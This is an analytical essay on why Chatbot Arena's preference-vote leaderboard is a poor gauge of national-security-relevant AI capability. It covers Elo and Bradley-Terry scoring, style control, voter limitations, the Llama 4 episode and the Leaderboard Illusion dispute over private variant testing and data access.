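# Why chatbot leaderboards are a poor guide to AI capability that matters for national security

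## What is Chatbot Arena, and why do policymakers cite it?

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can ask two AI models the same question, read both answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023. The company that runs it, now called Arena, uses the votes to rank several hundred models. Technology reporters in the United States and China follow these rankings closely, and in 2026 writers on national security also cited them as evidence of how the two countries compare in AI.

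Most of the models on the site are large language models, which are neural networks that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write an answer by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers usually compare them with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, by benchmark results or, as on Arena, by votes.

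Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and models lose that status quickly. GPT-4 was OpenAI's frontier model in early 2023, but the original version ranked 307th on the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026.

For security, it also matters whether a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. Developers of open-weight models publish them, while customers can reach a closed model only through the company's app or programming interface. A company can shut off access to a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, explained to readers in the US Congress that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights while the leading American ones mostly do not.

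### From student project to company

People ask chatbots open-ended questions, and it is very hard to write a program to grade the answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed letting users judge them and turning the verdicts into ratings with the Elo system from competitive chess. The founders wanted a method that could handle many models without testing every pair and rate a new model after relatively few trials. They also wanted a "unique order", meaning that for any two models, the table should show which ranks higher or that they are tied. The unique order was an engineering choice made for developers' convenience, but it later allowed outsiders to read the table as the standings in a race.

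The first leaderboard, in May 2023, ranked nine models using about 4,700 votes from a single week, most of them on questions in English. Vicuna-13B, which the organisers had built, came first with a rating of 1169. ChatGLM-6B, from Tsinghua University in China, came fifth with 985. The large commercial models were missing, though the organisers had just added ChatGPT and Claude to the site, and votes on them would count in later editions.

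Chatbot Arena grew quickly under its organisers at LMSYS, a research collective with roots at Berkeley, and LMSYS (2024) soon counted more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models. In September 2024 the project moved to its own site, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said the move would give it more independence. The project later became LMArena. By April 2025 it had covered more than 400 models and run over 300 tests of models not yet released, according to LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)*.

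That same month the project became a business. According to Zhang's company profile, *LMArena*, the firm was founded by Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who had started the site as doctoral students, and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica. Investors put in $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. The second round tripled the company's valuation from seven months earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Later in January the company renamed itself Arena, saying it had outgrown the language models that "LM" stood for.

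Arena earns its income by selling evaluations, and its *FAQ* lists "model labs" among the customers, so the company takes money from some of the developers whose products it ranks. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos told users that this business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by the end of June 2026. He also said the platform had more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes.

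The 82 million votes cover the whole platform, which now has more than a dozen separate boards. The text board, which developed directly from the 2023 table, displays the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" In late November 2026 it listed 427 models, based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Google, Meta and Anthropic held all of the top fifteen places. Vicuna 13B, which ranked first in the first week, was 393rd.

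On the WebDev board, a user describes a web page or small application, two anonymous models each build it, and the user tries out both before voting. Other boards rank models that make images or video, search the web or read documents. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records the addition of a board for agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) in June 2026, one for complete web applications in July, and in October an "Alignment Index" of failures such as unauthorized actions. The agent board relies on signs from users' working sessions, such as retries and file downloads, rather than on votes alone. Because the boards differ so much, a claim that a model is "first on Arena" means little unless it specifies the board.

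### Why the ranking spread

Policymakers cite the ranking partly because it is free and open to everyone. A reporter or congressional aide can look up a model's position in a minute and needs no technical training to read it, since each model has one score and a higher score is better.

Policymakers also cite Arena because it ranks new models quickly. According to its changelog, Arena added new models to at least one of its leaderboards on 18 of the 30 days of September 2026. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Arena added it to the text, code and agent leaderboards all on 16 June. Government testers and academic researchers rarely work that fast, so an Arena ranking is often among the first comparisons available for a new model.

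For anyone interested in geopolitics, though, the main attraction is probably that Arena ranks American and Chinese models on one scale. Chinese journalists use it to make this comparison. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly column on Arena's rankings, reported in early September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the text board with 1,507 points and that the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was twelfth with 1,489. The column's headline, however, was that several Chinese models had just entered the front-end coding board and an Alibaba model had reached the top three for video. Arena has so many boards that a writer can nearly always find one where their own country's models are doing well, or one where a rival's are alarmingly close.

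In the same column, IT之家 warned readers that the rankings reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability, that scores from different leaderboards should not be compared, and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties. Most Western coverage would benefit from the same warnings.

Arena is one of several rankings cited in documents written for American lawmakers. Luong, an analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cites Arena in *Two Loops* only to show that by October 2025 models from Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese firms had overtaken Meta's in popularity there. That is a fair use of a popularity ranking. Luong measured the gap in capability with composite scores, including an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from 39 benchmarks. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified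 to the House committee on competition with China, likewise relied on a chart from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to show that Chinese models were several months or more behind. So there is less evidence that officials rely on Arena in particular than its fame suggests. But the wider habit of reading public leaderboards as a measure of national standing is clearly established, and Arena's is the best known of the leaderboards that run on votes.

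### GLM-5.2 and the Five Eyes warning

A column from June 2026 is an example of this habit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which is widely read in Washington, set out to explain a joint warning from the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. The column gave the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models as one reason for the warning, and its main example was GLM-5.2. The model's maker, Z.ai, is a spinoff of Tsinghua University, which produced the Chinese entry in Arena's first table. Z.ai has been on the US Commerce Department's list of restricted entities since January 2025.

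Axios cited two rankings as proof. GLM-5.2 ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and cost about a fifth as much to run. It ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on Arena's web development board. The US government had just placed Fable 5 under export controls, and Anthropic had responded by cutting off everyone's access, so Axios concluded that GLM-5.2 was "the best-performing model you can actually use right now."

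GLM-5.2 did rank second on the WebDev board of Arena (2026). On 19 June it scored 1,593, behind Fable 5 at 1,654, from a pool of 391,241 votes on 90 models. But the board's description limits it to "front-end web development tasks", meaning the part of a website that users see and click on. The result impressed the software developer Simon Willison because GLM-5.2 does not accept images as input, which ought to be a handicap in visual design. The claim that GLM-5.2 was the best model available also depended on the choice of board. Arena (2026) reported in the same round of announcements that the model had entered the new agent ranking in tenth place.

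GLM-5.2 has also done well outside Arena. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it scored 34.3 percent on PostTrainBench, which asks an AI agent to improve four smaller language models by further training. That was slightly above Claude Opus 4.8 and several points above Fable 5. But the Arena votes don't show that GLM-5.2 is good at cyberattacks, which were what worried the Five Eyes, because the voters were judging web pages. A model that is good at writing software may well be good at breaking into it too, but that has to be established by testing, and the Arena votes didn't test it.

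A companion story, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, came closer to identifying the problem when it reported "industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk." The story itself illustrates the confusion. It cited Stanford's AI Index as finding that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality, and in the next line cited David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as putting the American lead at six to nine months. It also quoted a security company's chief executive who doubted that China had the chips and data to compete at the frontier. These statements may be about different things, in which case they need not contradict one another.

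### Three meanings of "relevant to national security"

The same Axios story said officials and lawmakers fear that powerful Chinese AI could strengthen surveillance, cyber operations and military decision-making. They also have a separate, commercial worry, which is that cheap open models will appeal to companies around the world. Much of the confusion over leaderboards comes from treating such worries as a single quantity called "AI capability", and it helps to separate them into three kinds.

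Dangerous capabilities are those an attacker could use against a country: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The attacker may be a foreign government, a criminal gang or one person. If anyone can download the model, its developer's nationality is secondary.

Military and intelligence usefulness is the value of AI to a state's own armed forces and spy agencies, for example in sorting intelligence, planning operations or guiding drones. This value depends on how the state's AI compares with a rival's. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the military to integrate AI into a range of its systems, arguing that "speed wins".

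The most indirect of the three is the economic and industrial base, meaning the factories, energy supply, chips and productivity on which national power depends in the long run. Congress has treated it as a security matter for 25 years. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026) traces its mandate to October 2000, when lawmakers told it to report each year on what trade and economic relations with China mean for national security. Luong applies that outlook to AI and argues that as cheap open models spread through Chinese factories and logistics firms, each deployment yields data that nobody can scrape from the internet. The data improve the models, which leads to more deployment. American controls on advanced chips do little to interrupt this cycle, because much of the work needs only small models adapted to a single task.

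There is disagreement over whether this belongs under national security at all. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, accept that military AI carries strategic risks, but they find the case for an economic race "weaker still". They argue that AI products show few of the network effects that would lock in an early leader. Customers switch on price and convenience, and the laboratories trade places on the leaderboards every month. In their view, an American lead would be worth having, as in any other competitive industry, but would not justify setting aside the usual weighing of costs and benefits in regulation.

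The disagreement is about whether an advantage gained by using AI widely builds on itself or is lost to competitors. Luong explains how it could build on itself but offers only scattered evidence, such as a factory in Guangdong where AI-assisted quality inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent. Luong also reports some contrary evidence, noting that a co-founder of Z.ai has called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Arbel and Tokson rely on how quickly model-building techniques are copied, but techniques are far easier to copy than a factory's production records. The question is open, and chatbot votes are unlikely to settle it, because the small vision model Luong has in mind for inspecting parts on a production line is not a chatbot and would have no reason to appear on Arena's text board.

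## What does an Arena score measure?

An Arena score estimates how often the site's users prefer one model's answers to other models' answers, on prompts they wrote themselves. This is useful information, and Arena collects a lot of it. But the score is not a percentage, a count of correct answers or a mark out of a maximum, and many misreadings come from treating it as one of these.

### From a prompt to a vote

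Arena's users write their own prompts and judge the answers without a marking scheme. In *Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) expected that a large crowd would not apply a grading rubric consistently, so they asked only for a comparison. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The user can vote at once or keep talking to both until one seems better. They can vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The models' names appear after the vote. Arena doesn't count votes from users who already know the names, and the founders also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker.

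The software pairs models partly at random, but favours pairs whose relative strength is still uncertain, because a vote between an excellent model and a hopeless one adds little information. The score calculation later corrects for this imbalance by giving more weight to votes on pairs that come up rarely.

Since May 2026, the leaderboard has also counted votes from ordinary chats with a single model, a tenth of which Arena had begun turning into battles between two. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Users in these battles also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both biases and subtracts them.

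### From votes to a score

The Elo ratings of the first leaderboards changed after each vote. Arena later moved to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that fits all the votes together and gives each competitor one number for its strength. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. If A and B were the only models and A won 640 of 1,000 votes, the best-fitting difference in strength would be the natural logarithm of 640/360, or about 0.58. With hundreds of models, the software fits all the results at once, so A's score also depends on how A and B each did against the other models.

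To get numbers that look like chess ratings, Arena multiplies the strengths by about 174 and adds a constant. In those units the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a 91 percent chance of winning the vote. A 100-point lead means a 64 percent chance, and two models with equal scores should split their votes evenly.

The formula uses only the difference between A and B, so adding the same number to every model's score would not change any prediction. The level of the scale is therefore arbitrary. In 2025 Arena set it by fixing one older model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 points and scoring all the others relative to it.

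The formula also has no term for a tie. A common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) did when computing Elo ratings from Arena votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that 18.7 percent were ties and another 17.0 percent were "both are bad". How one treats ties hardly affects the ranking, since ratings that left them out correlated at 0.999 with the main ones.

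An Arena score doesn't show whether the answers were any good. Chen and colleagues followed 14 pairs of models that had not changed, and the share of "both are bad" votes on those pairs rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent in about five months. Over the whole period, the average model in the battles improved by 245 points, yet the overall share of these votes was about 20 percent at both the start and the end. Users seem to have raised their standards about as fast as the models improved. When they did pick a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start. This is good evidence that votes can rank models consistently, but an official can't tell from a score of 1,500 whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

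Each score comes with a 95 percent confidence interval, which shows how far the score might move if Arena collected a different batch of votes of the same kind. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which released the ranking code to the public, includes a small example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points (interval 1,118 to 1,131) and DeepSeek-R1-0528 is seventh with 1,074 (interval 1,067 to 1,082). Chiang and colleagues proposed a cautious rule in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. By that rule DeepSeek's model would be third in this example, because only two of the six models listed above it are clearly ahead.

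These intervals reflect only random variation in the votes. They would be just as narrow if all the voters overlooked the same flaws.

### The gap between the United States and China

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". Its main evidence is Arena's text leaderboard. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The report describes this 39-point gap as a lead of 2.7 percent.

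The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), did the same, putting the American lead at 9.26 percent in January 2024 and 1.70 percent in February 2025. Its chart labels the February scores as 1,385 and 1,362, a gap of 23 points. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, a graphic that uses the same data, gives the January 2024 gap as 103 points.

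The formula converts each of these gaps into the chance that a voter who picks a winner picks the American model. The table's last column shows what Stanford's percentages would have been if Arena had set its scale 1,000 points higher.

| Month | AI Index edition | Gap in points | Gap as Stanford reports it | Chance that the American model wins the vote | Percentage with 1,000 points added to every score |
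|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2025 | 103 | 9.26% | 64% | 4.9% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 23 | 1.70% | 53% | 1.0% |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% | 0.2% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% | 1.6% |

The percentages have no meaning, because they depend on where Arena chose to start counting. Stanford gets 2.7 percent by dividing 39 by 1,464, but the 1,464 would change with a different starting point. Calling 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C has the same problem, since it is no longer true in Fahrenheit. The shift in the table's last column is realistic. In the Arena-Rank example the leading model has 1,124 points, and a rival 39 points behind it would trail by 3.6 percent, with the same 56 percent chance of losing the vote. The 2026 report also gives two percentages for a single gap. The best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open-weight model is 3.3 percent in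 the chapter's highlights and 3.4 percent in the text, apparently because one calculation divides by the higher score and the other by the lower.

The error becomes more serious when someone compares these percentages with differences in test scores. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" and in the next sentence put the 2023 gap at between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points "across major benchmarks". The 2023 figures are differences in the share of test questions that models got right, where zero means no right answers. A reader would conclude that the American lead had shrunk to about a tenth of its former size. On Arena itself, the American model's expected share of the votes fell from 64 percent in January 2024 to 56 percent in March 2026, so the lead did narrow, but by much less. Stanford HAI's briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025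 Policy Highlights* (2025), uses the same kind of percentage as the 2.7% figure when it states that the gap between the first and tenth models on Arena fell from 11.9 to 5.4 percent.

The table has two rows for February 2025 because the two editions give different gaps for that month. The 2026 edition uses scores that Arena has adjusted for style, which is probably why its gap is 5 points rather than 23. Joining the two series into one line from 103 to 23 to 39 would therefore be a mistake. In the 2026 edition's series, the American lead grew from 5 points to 39 in the 13 months before Stanford declared the gap closed, although the report says the gap fluctuated during that time.

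A 56 percent win rate is close to parity for the average Arena prompt, but an average can hide large differences on some prompts. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the open-weight model Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97 percent of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53 percent of those on film recommendations, which correspond to gaps of about 585 and 23 Arena points. The samples were small and the models are now very old, but the mechanism should still hold. When a prompt is easy, both models answer it well and the vote is close to random, so the more easy prompts users send, the closer together all the models' scores will be. A 39-point overall gap is therefore compatible with either a much larger gap or no gap at all on difficult technical work.

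### Style control

In the summer of 2024, Arena's users complained that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, and that the Claude models ranked lower than users' experience with them suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that this was partly because voters respond to an answer's length and formatting as well as its content.

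Their remedy, style control, adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. For each vote, the software records how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. It then estimates a weight for each difference at the same time as the models' strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Here each z is a difference in style and each g is its weight. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. If long answers tend to win no matter which model writes them, the length term accounts for that advantage, and a model that won votes by being wordy gets a lower score.

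Adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had a far larger effect than any kind of formatting.

Li and colleagues cautioned that their regression can't fully separate padding from useful detail, because nobody assigned lengths to answers at random. A model that sets out its reasoning on a maths problem writes a longer answer and often a better one, so style control may rate it too low.

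The adjustment can also leave in the effect of any kind of charm it doesn't measure. By 2025 newer models had become more emotionally expressive, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and a five-step scale of sentiment to the adjustment. Arena repeated its warning about hidden causes for this version. No list of style features will correct for a confident falsehood, because the voting data don't record whether an answer was true.

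Style control also doesn't cover every board. Arena's public dataset has adjusted and unadjusted versions for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version for WebDev, where GLM-5.2 came second in June 2026. This is reasonable, because appearance is part of what makes a web page good. But appearance may have had a large effect on the ranking that Axios cited in its story about cyberattacks.

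### Who votes, and what do they ask?

The best public description of Arena's users dates from early 2024. By January of that year about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, and Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Today's audience of more than 10 million visitors a month must be broader. Arena says it includes students, developers and "everyday users" but gives no proportions. Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1 percent of voters cast 22 percent of the votes from 2023 and 2024 on unchanged models.

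In Arena's early data, 77 percent of conversations were in English and 5 percent in Chinese. So when the AI Index uses Arena to compare American and Chinese models, it is probably comparing them mainly on English prompts, which may not be what a Chinese ministry or factory cares about.

The conversations were short, averaging 1.3 turns, with an average prompt of 95 tokens (perhaps 70 words) and an average answer of 269 tokens. The subjects varied widely. Automatic sorting found 600 topic clusters, the largest of which made up only 1 percent of the total. But LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that so many first-time users just said hello that the organisers began removing duplicates to keep them from distorting the scores. At the same time, they introduced a separate ranking for difficult prompts.

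Arena's users also disagree with one another. Gârbacea and colleagues built a separate ranking for each of 115 active voters and compared it with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04, or almost none, with the Bradley-Terry model. They concluded that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most individuals. However, these voters wrote only 59 different prompts each on average, spread over about 20 models, so each voter judged each model only about six times, and much of the disagreement could be noise. The votes also come from Arena's early days. Still, even with a correlation of 0.43, the model ranked first overall could easily be the wrong choice for a particular user or agency.

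Arena has users write the questions and compares models with each other, which reduces two problems with fixed tests. The first is that a published test's questions and answers can end up in the internet text that developers use to train models, so a model may do well from memory. Arena's prompts are mostly new. Its *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about 75 percent of each day's prompts differed significantly from any on an earlier day. Most of the repeats were greetings. The second problem is that a fixed test does little to rank the best models once they all score almost the same. In early 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the leading 15 models all scored between 87 and about 91 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Arena's scores have no maximum because they come from comparisons between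 models.

Fresh prompts guard against memorisation, but they don't stop developers from tuning a model to the tastes of Arena's voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that this is easier when developers can test many versions in private. New questions also usually come without an answer key, so the result depends on whether the voter can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### What can voters judge?

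Arena's founders tested early on whether users' votes matched more careful judgments. They gave 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models to graduate students at Berkeley, who checked the facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The students agreed with Arena's users 73 to 83 percent of the time. They agreed with each other 79 percent of the time for one pair of models and 90 percent for the other. Chiang and the other founders considered this good enough and attributed most of the disagreement with users to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

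When voters miss errors like these, they give the more accurate model too little credit, and the gap between the models looks smaller than it is. Arena's users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b 81 percent of the time, while the two students preferred it 89 and 87 percent of the time. The users' votes correspond to a lead of about 250 Arena points, and the students' votes to a lead of 330 to 370.

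In *Style Over Substance*, a 2025 study with a similar result, Wu and Aji gave ordinary and expert raters answers with deliberate flaws. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained bad grammar. Neither experiment used today's frontier models or questions at the limit of expert knowledge. Voters probably do worse on such questions, since the mistakes that remain in a strong model's answers are harder to spot.

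Votes do carry information about ability. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimated that improvements in models' intelligence account for 61 percent of what the average user gains from better language models, and 71 percent for coding. The share is probably higher for coding because a user can run a program and see whether it works. Arena itself now treats preference and accuracy as different things, and in July 2026 it began to rank models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by votes (*Product Changelog*, 2026).

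Harder prompts are only a partial remedy. They separate strong models from weak ones better than greetings do, but voters are least able to check the answers to them. Someone who asks how a virus evades the immune system and gets two fluent, contradictory explanations will often have to choose the one that sounds better. Answers to security questions are even harder to check, because doing so may take a laboratory or a copy of the computer system in question. The founders acknowledged that their study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. They used an automatic filter to flag unsafe requests, which made up about 3 percent of the total.

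Votes are also a weak test of reliability. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one gives a disastrous answer 2 percent of the time and voters always notice. The safer model would win 51 percent of the votes, a lead of 7 points, and the margin of error on a single model's score in the Arena-Rank example is between 6 and 16 points. Missing such a difference hardly matters for everyday chat, but an air force or a power company would want to know about it before anything else.

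A vote on a short exchange also can't show whether a model can work alone for hours, keep track of a plan and recover from its own mistakes. Arena's agent board tries to measure this from users' working sessions, but this has proved hard in its first months. One of its measures, "steerability", originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and one that got things right the first time got no credit. Arena changed the measure in September 2026. Two weeks later it rewrote its measure of command-line errors after finding that the old rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures. That rewrite shifted many models' positions.

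## How easily can the ranking be distorted?

Even if voters judged every answer well, the ranking could still mislead. Developers choose which versions of their models to enter, Arena chooses how often to show each one, and anyone with a browser can vote.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and a version of it took second place on Arena. Meta had tuned that version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters, but published the weights of a different one.

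Arena responded to users' questions with a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted the rules as Arena expected. Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policies.

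The second-place score belonged to a version of the model that Meta had not published. An attacker could download only the published version, so the score described the wrong model for judging the risk of misuse.

### The best of many scores

At the end of that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented Llama 4 as the extreme case of a common practice. A team led by Shivalika Singh of Cohere Labs combined records of about two million battles with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers. Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so the team wrote a script that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves.

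The team traced 64 private models to ten developers. Meta had 27 on the main board and 16 on the board for images, while Google had 10 and Amazon 7. The only Chinese companies on the list, Alibaba and StepFun, had one each. These counts are rough, because a model's answer about its origin can be wrong and because the three months included Meta's preparations for Llama 4. But if private testing raised anyone's scores in early 2025, it probably helped American companies more than Chinese ones.

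Cohere has an interest in the matter because its models compete on Arena. The researchers disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

Testing many versions and publishing only the best result raises the published score even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters four identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,400. If each copy collects 3,000 votes, chance typically moves its score by about 6 points in either direction. The four copies might score 1,394, 1,398, 1,401 and 1,407. If the company publishes only the best result, the public sees 1,407. A competitor with an equally good model and only one entry will score 1,400 on average.

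The gain grows slowly with the number of copies. If the errors follow a bell curve, it averages about 10 points for ten copies, 13 for 27 and 14 for 50. Singh's team used an approximation that gives 17.7 points for 50 copies, and Arena's simulation gave about 11. All of these gains are much smaller than the 39-point gap between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026, but larger than the 5-point gap that Stanford's 2026 report gives for February 2025.

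The paper also reports much larger gains, of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected to these figures in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. The simulation behind them assumed real differences in quality between the variants, and the size of the gain depended entirely on the size chosen for those differences. Arena argued that a benchmark is supposed to pick the best of several different models.

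Arena is mostly right about this. In an example in the paper's appendix, the variants' true scores have a typical spread of 20 points. By the bell-curve calculation, the best result among 50 such variants would be about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points would reflect a real preference among Arena's users. The other 4 or so would come from luck, and new votes would gradually remove them. However, the company would still have had 50 chances to find out what Arena's users like, compared with one for a competitor with a single entry.

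Singh's team also tried multiple entries on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the results were within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't address the complaint that a company can keep the lucky result and discard the unlucky one. Readers who ignore the intervals can also mistake a gap in rank caused by chance for a difference in quality.

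Arena also denied favouring any developer. It said all of them could test as many variants as its systems had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. Since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This is a good answer to the charge that Arena shut competitors out, but a weaker one to the charge that only some developers knew they could enter several variants at once. The researchers had found no private models from academic laboratories, and Arena promised in the same reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test more than one variant.

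Arena's remaining defence was that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. This rule is meant to stop a company from advertising the score of a model that nobody can use, although that had just happened with Llama 4. It doesn't stop a company from testing 27 versions and releasing the one that scored highest. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that Arena had not addressed this. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores.

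### Access to users' questions

Private tests also give developers data, because a company that runs its own model for Arena sees every question users ask it. Testing more models therefore gives the company more questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent. Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in about 34 percent of sampled battles, compared with about 3 percent for the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. These rates are approximate because each daily sample held only 100 to 200 battles.

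Arena also disputed the paper's figure for open models' share. It said the share was 40.9 percent, and that the paper's 8.8 percent left out models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. This disagreement was mostly about definitions. The paper's figure, 8.9 percent in the current version, covers only models whose licences allow almost unrestricted reuse. Adding the 29.7 percent for other open-weight models gives 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure. Arena's correction doesn't affect the finding that two companies had received about 40 percent of the data. To explain that imbalance, Arena says it shows the best models more often because users enjoy them, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best models.

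To test whether training on Arena data helps, Singh's team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, taking 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples from Arena battles and keeping everything else the same. Another AI model compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users. The team also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

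| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 percent as a relative gain of 112 percent. Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the figure can't be a gain on Arena. Rankings on ArenaHard had matched Arena's closely in the past, but they might match less well for models trained on Arena-style questions. The experiment still gives good reason to think that training on Arena data makes a model better at the kind of question Arena's users ask, and the MMLU column shows no matching gain in general knowledge. Users also repeat questions often enough for old ones to be useful. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again, word for word, in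 January.

Arena said it is "a positive thing" if its data help developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, The Decoder reported. That view is reasonable for consumer products, but a higher score can mislead an official who takes it as a sign that a model has become more capable in general.

### Retired models

Arena can't keep every model in its battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 205 of the 243 public models as "silently deprecated" in March and April 2025, meaning they had almost stopped appearing in battles. Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. In total, 80 percent of proprietary models and 88 percent of open-weight ones had been deprecated, officially or silently, which is a real difference but not a large one.

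A retired model keeps the score it earned on older questions, even as the mix of questions changes. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24 to 44 percent. A model that was unusually good at Russian but retired early would not benefit from that shift. The old results also affect the scores of active models, because the Bradley-Terry method estimates all the scores together from all the votes.

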